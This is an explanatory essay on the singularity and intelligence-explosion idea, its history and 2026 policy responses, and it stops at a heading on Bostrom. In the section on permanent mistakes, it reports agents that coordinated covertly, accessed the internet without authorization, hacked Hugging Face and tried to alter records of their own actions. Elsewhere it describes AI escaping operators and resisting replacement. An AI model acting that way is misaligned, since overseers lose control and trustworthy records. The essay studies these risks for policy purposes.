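# The technological singularity and public policy: forecast, metaphor and plans for survival

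## What the singularity and the intelligence explosion are

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that earlier ways of predicting human affairs stop working. Writers usually expect that intelligence to come from artificial intelligence (AI), though some have suggested networks, brain interfaces or biology. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, so that years of AI progress happen in months or less. Most accounts of how a singularity would come about rely on such a loop, but the two ideas are separate. A person could expect an intelligence explosion but think forecasters would still cope tolerably well, or expect enhanced human brains to make the future unpredictable without any machine designing another.

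### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, explains the term with the function y = 1/x. As x shrinks toward zero, y grows without limit, and at zero y is undefined. Astrophysicists borrowed the word for the center of a black hole, where theory predicts zero volume and infinite density.

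A growth curve has a finite-time singularity if it reaches infinity at a fixed date. For example, y = 1/(T − t) reaches infinity when the time t reaches T. An exponential curve, which doubles at regular intervals, becomes very steep but is finite on every date. The term doesn't have to mean a literal infinity when applied to history. Kurzweil expects growth rates to stay finite "although extraordinarily large", and uses "singularity" to describe how the change would look to people living through it.

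The earliest use of "singularity" about human history that Kurzweil cites is in an obituary, *John von Neumann*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam had been friends for 25 years with von Neumann, who created much of game theory and worked on early electronic computers. Ulam recalled that one of their conversations had centered on accelerating technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity", a point in history after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

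That sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, published a year after von Neumann's death, and Ulam does not say who supplied the word "singularity". Kurzweil nevertheless prints it as von Neumann's own statement. The sentence also does not mention intelligent machines. Vernor Vinge noticed this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the paper that set out the modern idea under that name, and commented that von Neumann still seemed to have "normal progress" in mind. Ulam's obituary does mention von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata and his interest in the nervous system, so von Neumann must have been close to the idea of machine minds, but Ulam does not connect that idea to the remark.

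### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of the feedback loop came from the statistician Irving John (Jack) Good. He worked with Alan Turing in Hut 8 at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking center, and the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* describes him as the main statistician under Turing. He then followed Turing to the University of Manchester before returning to British intelligence, according to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009). He later became one of the founders of modern Bayesian inference, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in. In 1967 he briefly advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

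Good developed the argument in stages. His own references trace it to a 1951 book review, and Good (1959) set out its core in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. Once a machine is good enough, he argued, people can use it to design a better one, and at that point an "explosion" will occur.

Three years later, Good (1962) described the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach the level of a baby at many times the expense, and that of "the baby Newton" for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, explain to it how it was built, and set it to work designing a bigger and much cheaper successor. Development in science would then become explosive, meaning "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".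 Medicine, for instance, would make giant strides every month. Good thought a ceiling on machine intelligence was unlikely, but if there was one, the main hope for explosive progress would be specially bred human geniuses.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the most quoted version of the intelligence explosion argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

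Readers often see the passage without the condition that the machine be docile. Kurzweil quotes it at the head of a section and stops just before that clause, and Good left the clause out when he restated the claim in his conclusions. The shortened sentence reads as a promise about invention, but the full claim depends on the machine being docile, which the argument gives no reason to expect.

By definition, a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines. It does not follow that each new machine will be enough of an improvement to keep the series going, or that the series will move quickly. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and most of the later dispute is about whether he was justified in saying so.

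### Vinge's singularity

Good had no special name for the event that his loop would bring about, but Vinge gave it one. Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote prize-winning science fiction, according to Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* (March 2024). He first wrote about a coming "technological singularity" in the magazine *Omni* in 1983. Ten years later, he explained the idea more fully in a paper for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute.

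Vinge defines the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Its cause would be the creation, by technology, of entities with greater than human intelligence, and he saw four ways to get there:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
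- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge called the approach through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification. The term now covers any attempt to raise human intellectual ability with tools, networks or biology instead of building separate machine minds. He suspected that this was much easier than AI, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved", and he thought the Internet might produce superhuman intelligence before anything else on his list. Having several routes also made him more confident that one would work. That confidence is a bit generous, because by his own account the first three of the four routes depend in large part on the same trend in computer hardware and would stall if it did.

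He argued by analogy that the change would be sudden. Animals can solve new problems, but often no faster than natural selection can test solutions on living bodies. Humans can test solutions in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such simulations faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals, and that they would work, among other things, on creating yet more intelligent minds even more quickly.

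For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he argued, fast technical progress would produce only a glut of riches that society never properly absorbs. He also described how the singularity might fail to happen. Engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, performance would level off, and the world would have very powerful computers but no superhuman intelligence. He thought people would probably remember this period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

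Vernor Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in quality, which he illustrated by asking whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind. His complaint still has some force, because it is much easier to forecast what a million fast copies of a good engineer could do than to forecast the behavior of minds that think in ways no engineer can.

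### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for several claims. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three of them, each with a modest core version and a much bolder one.

The core claim of **accelerating change** is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that the acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which allow fairly precise predictions of when new technologies will arrive. Yudkowsky's leading example of an advocate is Kurzweil, whose version is called the "law of accelerating returns". Kurzweil (2004) says in *What's Your Law?* that evolution, and technology as its continuation, uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, so each stage goes faster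 than the last and the rate of progress rises exponentially.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated that the rate of fundamental technical innovation doubles every decade, so the 21st century will see on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That roughly matches the arithmetic, since a rate that doubles every ten years for a century accumulates about 15,000 such years. The doubling itself is harder to check. Kurzweil's main historical support is a set of charts that plot milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, against the time until the next milestone. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. He shows that fifteen separately compiled lists of milestones give the same picture, so the pattern doesn't depend on him picking events to fit. It could still arise because every compiler knows recent centuries in more detail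 than remote ones, and would list more closely spaced events near the present whether or not change had sped up.

In one sense, the singularity is a limit on prediction. Yudkowsky calls this the "event horizon", after the boundary of a black hole, because light from inside that boundary never reaches an outside observer. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. The core claim is that once technology improves on those brains, the future becomes different in kind and far stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that it becomes absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Similarly, you would have to play chess at the level of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it will move.

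Yudkowsky names Vinge as the advocate of this view, and Vinge did write of science-fiction authors who felt "an opaque wall across the future". The strong claim, that nothing about the world after the singularity can be predicted, goes too far. A spectator who can't predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will beat most human opponents. Vinge did not hold to the strong claim in practice, since he offered what he called "best guesses" about the world after the singularity, including that its minds would communicate at far higher bandwidth than speech allows.

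The core claim of Good's intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky also defends, is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a chain reaction in uranium, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits. Yudkowsky calls this "FOOM".

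In that comparison, the outcome depends on whether each improvement leads on average to more or fewer than one further improvement. If the average is 0.9, a single initial improvement yields ten in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the series has no finite sum, and only some outside limit can stop the process. Because a real feedback loop can still die out, someone can accept the core claim without accepting that an explosion will follow.

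Yudkowsky gives an example in which the strong claims of the three meanings conflict. A forecaster extends Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the computers of 2099. The forecaster accepts smooth acceleration, but contradicts the strong limit on prediction by assuming we can know what superhuman minds will build. The forecaster also keeps the old rate of progress after machines have taken over the design work, when a runaway loop would have sped up progress sharply. The core claims of the three meanings are compatible, and Yudkowsky thinks they support one another.

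Authors seldom keep to one category. Kurzweil predicts confidently to the end of the century, but he also describes scientists a thousand times more intelligent than today's making themselves more intelligent still, which is Good's loop. Vinge's paper describes the same loop, and in one passage he calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity, having earlier said the same of superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word, so he considers the limit on prediction its original meaning. But Ulam's sentence, 25 years older than the *Omni* article, describes both acceleration and a point beyond which familiar life cannot go on.

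### Today's vocabulary

"Superintelligence", a word Vinge was already using in 1993, has largely replaced Good's "ultraintelligent machine". It means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Good's definition was slightly stricter because it required the machine to outperform humans at all intellectual work.

The loop is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors without human involvement, and each is better at building the next. Good imagined this, but he also imagined a single machine improving itself. He described a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, and replied that such a machine could instead gradually improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment".

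Automation of AI research is a broader term, covering AI systems that do some or all of the work of the people who develop AI. Partial automation can speed up progress while people still choose the experiments and check the results. It becomes recursive self-improvement in the strict sense only when people no longer do any of the work. The term also marks a change in the argument. Good's explosion required a machine that surpassed everyone at everything, but a loop requires only machines that are good at AI research, which could exist while AI remained mediocre at plumbing or diplomacy. This starting condition is easier to meet and to measure than Good's.

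*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms are enough to accelerate progress, even with a fixed stock of computer chips. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs AI to design better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion needs AI to improve chip production as well. Forethought expects the software loop to be the first that AI can run by itself, and the fastest, because its main delay is the time needed to train a new model. It expects the chip production loop to come last, because it requires new factories. The machines Good described would design larger machines and acquire new equipment, so they would rely mostly on the slower loops.

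In discussions of the software loop, compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run them and test research ideas. Returns to research, written r, is the number of times software performance doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If r is 2, doubling the effort quadruples performance, and if r is 0.5, doubling performance takes four times the effort. In the simplest models, the loop accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1, much as Yudkowsky's chain reaction depends on how many further improvements each improvement triggers.

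Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. The early writers tended to expect a fast one. Good thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost", which would make the gap between them small. Vinge asked what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after the first superhuman machine, and answered only with an analogy to the rise of humankind. Neither man had measurements to support his view. An intelligence explosion can also have a slow takeoff, since a self-improvement loop can accelerate over years before its effects become dramatic. That would give governments far more time to react than Vinge's day or two.

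## Why the idea matters to governments

Lawmakers usually regulate a technology some years after companies release it and people find out what it does. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. An intelligence explosion could begin and end in that amount of time, and much of it could happen inside a few companies before the public saw any product.

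*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, is the fullest statement of why this should concern governments. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on the neural networks behind current AI. Others work for companies that are automating their own research and development (R&D). Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and the economist Anton Korinek lists Anthropic as a second employer. Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026) adds that all the authors wrote in a personal capacity and that Dawn Song, who signed as a Berkeley professor, is also a vice president at Meta.

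These ties give the warning some weight, since most of the relevant evidence is held inside the companies. Several authors' employers could also benefit from the warning, because a company gains when people believe its product is about to become enormously powerful, and large firms can often handle new rules more easily than small ones. However, the proposed measures, including on-site outside auditors, would fall mainly on those same employers.

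### The argument and its obstacles

Chan and colleagues focus on a software intelligence explosion, the loop that Forethought also expects to be fastest. In their account, better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds even better AI systems.

That workforce could be very large. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The leading companies now have thousands of people doing this work. The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert ability would cost no more to run than today's. It also assumes that the company would use all its computing power to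 run models, which would leave none for the AI researchers' experiments.

The loop then accelerates only if r, the returns to research, is above 1. The calculation uses estimates by the researchers Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. It starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months for software performance and, using averages from the same estimates, assumes that each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

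The same calculation, continued a little further, gives infinitely many doublings by about month 19, which is literally a finite-time singularity. The paper acknowledges that such models break down in the limit, because some problems must be solved in sequence and chips run only so fast. Month 17 is close enough to that limit that I would treat the tenfold figure as an illustration of what an r above 1 would mean, not as a forecast.

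The inputs are also uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90% credible interval for r extends below 1, where the loop would fade. The estimates also come from years in which developers' stock of chips grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. In that case, r would be lower once the stock stopped growing. Other errors could make the estimates too low. For example, most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run.

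The authors admit several further obstacles:

- **Compute.** Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips. If those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they do.
- **Data.** After 2028, new internet text will probably fall short of what developers need, even if progress doesn't speed up. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own checked attempts, but biology may need slow and costly experiments in the real world.
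- **Tasks that resist automation.** A few jobs that only people can do could hold up everything else. Theoretical work suggests that fast enough automation elsewhere could make up for this, but there is little evidence on which jobs those would be.
- **Waiting time.** A training run can take three months or more, however clever the system that designed it.

According to the paper, automation has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. The paper bases its case for action on the size of the stakes and on a mechanism that fits the evidence so far. It does not claim that an explosion is certain or give a probability.

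### What an explosion would change

The most direct effect would be on how much time governments have to act. In October 2024 the White House gave the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Department of Commerce, 180 days to pursue tests of at least two advanced models. That is fast for a government, but if AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, it would advance as much in those 180 days as it now does in about five years.

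Extra speed would do less harm if defenses sped up equally. Chan and colleagues think this might happen in cybersecurity, where attack and defense are both mostly digital. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine and give it to each recipient. A model able to help with biological weapons might also exist before anyone had adequate safeguards against its misuse.

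Small leads could also become decisive. Suppose one company or state is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a modest advantage at today's pace. If the leader's progress becomes ten times faster while the rival's stays the same, three months later the gap will equal about two and a half years of present-day progress. According to one argument, the checks between states, between companies and between branches of government work only while no party can vastly outthink the others. A state might turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and rivals who saw this coming would have a reason to strike or threaten first. Within a country, automating state functions would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be autocrat needs. None of this is inevitable, because rivals may catch up by copying and some advances favor defenders.

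A government might not know that any of it was happening. Companies use new systems internally before they release them, and an AI system can do a great deal of research without ever becoming a product. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, written around the launch of GPT-5, gives two views of how far this secrecy could go. Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that builds training data for automating software work, thought market pressure discouraged secrecy, because investors pay for a visible technical edge. Tom Davidson of Forethought, who later co-wrote the September paper, replied in effect that this could change, because once internal systems drive most of a company's progress, keeping the best ones private protects its lead. Davidson's point is more relevant here, since Erdil was describing the incentives of companies that still depended on human researchers.

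Some mistakes might also be permanent. Regulators normally learn by trial and error, which works as long as someone can recall the faulty product. If people withdraw from AI research, they lose both the chance to notice faults and the expertise to fix them. A system with the wrong goals could then pass those goals on to its successors. Chan and colleagues cite a recent incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, reached the internet without authorization, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. More capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers, where they would be hard to contain. Chan and colleagues include human extinction among the possible results.

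Benefits such as medical cures and new manufacturing methods might also arrive years or decades sooner, so a government that slows AI research makes some people wait longer for treatments they need. Some benefits would probably still arrive more slowly than the software advances, because even superhuman systems would need time for experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval.

### Three groups of recommendations

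One proposal is for governments to start by finding out what is happening inside AI companies. Companies would report standard indicators, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces, the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, and any incidents involving internal systems. They would also report how they divide research spending among staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers, because researchers need those figures to estimate r properly. Auditors might work inside the companies, as inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at power plants. The heaviest duties would apply only to companies near the frontier.

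The second group of measures would let governments steer and constrain an explosion. They include:

- safety requirements that a company must meet before it continues development;
- limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, or a "speed limit", as GovAI, the research center where Chan works, puts it in a summary under the same title;
- arrangements with data center operators to pause particular research workloads;
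- isolated networks, with no outside connection, for some tests and deployments;
- tools for checking whether companies and states keep to any future agreement to slow down.

To reduce the risk of war, the paper suggests that states share incident reports, rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games, and make clear how they would try to deter one another. It also suggests that governments consider tax incentives, prizes and grants of computing power for safety research and work on neglected medical problems.

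Limiting the speed of AI progress requires a good way to measure it, and there isn't one. The paper says it is unclear how a single measure of software quality should weigh cheaper systems against more capable ones, and that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is still "tricky". A badly designed power to pause research could also do harm. The paper points out that a government might use it to hold back every company except one it favors.

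The third group of proposed measures would prepare society. Governments would write emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. They would also learn to use AI safely in their own work so that they can respond faster. To protect checks on power, officials could require government AI systems to follow the law. They could also give citizens and other branches of government AI tools good enough to detect abuses. The group also includes funding for medical countermeasures against biological attacks.

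Many measures in the first and third groups, such as better audits and stocks of medicine, would be useful even if no intelligence explosion ever came. The case for the second group depends much more on taking the idea seriously, because few governments would build the means to halt research at a data center unless they feared something like it. Present-day strategists and campaigners disagree mostly about measures in this second group.

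### From a nanotechnology study to a test requirement

The idea had reached the US Congress by 2007, when the Joint Economic Committee published *Nanotechnology*, a study issued under the name of the Republican representative Jim Saxton. The study adopted an existing scheme of four generations of nanotechnology products and added a possible fifth, "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)". It cites Kurzweil for the assumptions behind such predictions: that competition keeps driving technology forward, that intelligent machines start making discoveries too complex for people, and that technology can solve most of today's problems.

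The study describes every exponential curve as eventually reaching a point of almost infinite growth, which no exponential curve does. It gives better reasons for expecting daily life to change more slowly than science. New discoveries take time to become products, and people and institutions resist change. Firms needed more than a decade to go from replacing office typewriters to reorganizing their supply chains around the Internet. This is still a good argument about the wider economy, but it is weaker inside an AI company, where the people who build a new system are also its first users.

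The White House addressed the subject in October 2016, in a report called *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces the main passage, which describes Good's loop and the fear that machines would escape human control, then concludes that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". The government's technology committee gave two reasons. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that AI as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks was at least decades away. It also judged that the right policies for the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. The committee said the best preparation was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to fund research on longer-term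 ones.

That was a reasonable position if there would be plenty of warning. President Obama stated this assumption in an interview that MIRI also quotes, suggesting that people might see general AI coming over three to five decades and that a later generation could "figure it out". Many experts who advised the White House agreed. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wrote that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligent AI. But the computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) that the officials had probably played down AI's importance to avoid alarming the public. The 2016 argument weakens as the expected warning time shrinks, because agreements, inspections and ways of checking compliance all take years to set up.

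Eight years later, in its October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, the White House told the AI Safety Institute to test whether models could "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". "Such capabilities" refers to the earlier items in the list, which are aiding cyberattacks, speeding up work on biological or chemical weapons, and carrying out malicious behavior autonomously. The tests were therefore meant to find out whether AI could produce dangerous AI, a narrower question than whether it could speed up AI research in general. Testing was voluntary for companies and was to take place before a model's public release, by which time its developer might have been using it for research for months.

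Transformer lists both this memorandum and the EU AI Act among the documents that treat AI-developed AI as a key concern, but binding rules on the subject are still limited. Chan and colleagues examined the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models and two state laws from the same year, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. They concluded that existing frameworks either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators to report. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found that knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

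### Bills on superintelligence and self-improvement

In 2026, members of the US Congress began to put these terms into bills. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on March 25, and it went to the Commerce Committee. The findings in a Senate draft from the day before quote a call by Hinton, Bengio and others for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The bill's own ban applies to the construction of new data centers, and would last until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI.

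Representative George Whitesides sponsored a second proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026). It would authorize the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology to make "certain assessments" and would set requirements for some memorandums of understanding on AI. The draft of August 20 does not yet name the committee that would consider it. Of the bills described here, this one comes closest in purpose to the September paper's call for visibility.

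The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that shows, or that someone could easily modify to show, capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government.

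The words "match or" make the first definition much wider than the usual one. It would include a system that was only as good as people at a broad range of tasks, which most writers would call human-level AI. The bill also partly covers recursive self-improvement. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction, or to modify their own functions. Courts or the new department would have to decide what counts as a system modifying its own functions. Rewriting its own software presumably would, but it is less clear whether designing a separate successor would.

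*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that penalties under the bill could reach 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it had no number when its sponsors presented it. Milder proposals have wider support. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes one from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports.

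### The leaders' call and the Paris declaration

National leaders made their own appeal in the same week that Sanders and Casar presented their bill. The office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on September 21. In it, the leaders make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to judge the risks.
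2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in all regions access to expertise.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The United States and China are the two countries most likely to host an intelligence explosion.

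The leaders warn that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks, but they do not mention self-improving AI. Their first request concerns testing before deployment, which leaves the same gap as the 2024 memorandum if "deployment" means public release. Their third request could more easily cover self-improving AI, since states could agree on a threshold for automated research, but the leaders do not propose one.

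President Trump, speaking at the UN General Assembly that week, rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Roll Call also quotes him as saying of the race with China that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The September paper similarly claims that small leads could become decisive, but Trump draws the opposite conclusion. A government that expects the winner to take everything, and doesn't trust its rivals to slow down, sees slowing down as surrender. This is why Chan and colleagues put so much weight on tools for verifying agreements.

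Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the next declaration in Paris on November 9. France had not signed in September. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists companies as signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. American companies accepted commitments that their government had not signed. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, particularly misuse and risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

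In a commitment that applies more directly to research inside companies, the signatories agree to meet safety standards "across the model lifecycle", with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation. A model's life begins well before its release, so authorities could read this as covering the months in which a company uses a new system to build the next one.

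## The case that an intelligence explosion is a real forecast

Most of the limits on AI research that governments have begun to discuss make sense only if an intelligence explosion could happen. People who expect one still rely on the argument that Good published in 1965. Philosophers have since filled in the steps he left out, and AI companies are building systems that the argument might apply to.

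### Good's argument in five steps

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine will be able to design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Each new machine will be enough of an improvement, and will arrive soon enough, to keep the process going and speed it up.
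5. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

Good stated every step except step 4. Step 1 was a guess about engineering. Good believed that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, but today's developers have made great progress by training networks on data without much understanding of either. Step 2 is hard to dispute. Step 3 is plausible because people built the first machine. If it is better at design than they are, it should be able to improve on their best work, which includes the machine itself.

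The argument could fail at step 4, because a machine could outdo every human engineer and still need thirty years to produce a successor 2% better than itself.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

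1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so this is much more cautious than Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, an energy shortage, a legal ban or an AI's own reluctance to build a successor could block any of the three steps.

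Chalmers defends the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that engineers could eventually copy in software. He also argues that engineers should be able to produce intelligence faster than evolution did, because evolution had no foresight. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block objected that a machine could behave just like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behavior. This measure is enough for a forecast, because a system that produces superintelligent work will change the world whether or not it is conscious. Hubert Dreyfus argued that the brain does not work by following symbolic rules, but he allowed that it might work more like a network of simple connected units. Current AI works roughly this way, so his objection has little force here.

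The second premise depends on how people first reach human-level AI. Some methods are hard to extend. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. A perfect software copy of a brain would be similarly hard to extend. Machine learning is easier to extend because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Since today's leading systems come from machine learning, this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

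The third premise contains Good's missing step, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total increase never exceeds about 21%. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

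Even then, a fixed percentage gain per generation is not very explosive. At one generation a year, a hundredfold increase would take half a century. Chalmers adds the "speed explosion", an idea from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI designers need two years to double the speed of their own hardware. The faster designers need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. Physical limits would stop the doubling at some point, but Chalmers sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near them.

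Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough to produce a computer rather than "nothing of importance". In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Thorstad is right, and the Turing example can't support a claim about dozens of generations. Chalmers himself had identified the thesis as the most promising point to attack. When he answered 26 commentaries on his paper in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he was a little disappointed that none of them had concentrated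 on it.

Another common objection is that intelligence is too vague a concept to support the argument. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's 2010 paper does define them, though only by comparison with people. It also shows that the argument can do without the concept of intelligence. It needs only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science or waging war. This answers the objection, but the link needs its own evidence, because programming ability could explode while the ability to settle a political dispute hardly changed.

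Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people or AI systems might choose not to create more intelligent AI. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they mostly agreed that the US government would not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

### Bostrom's equation for speed

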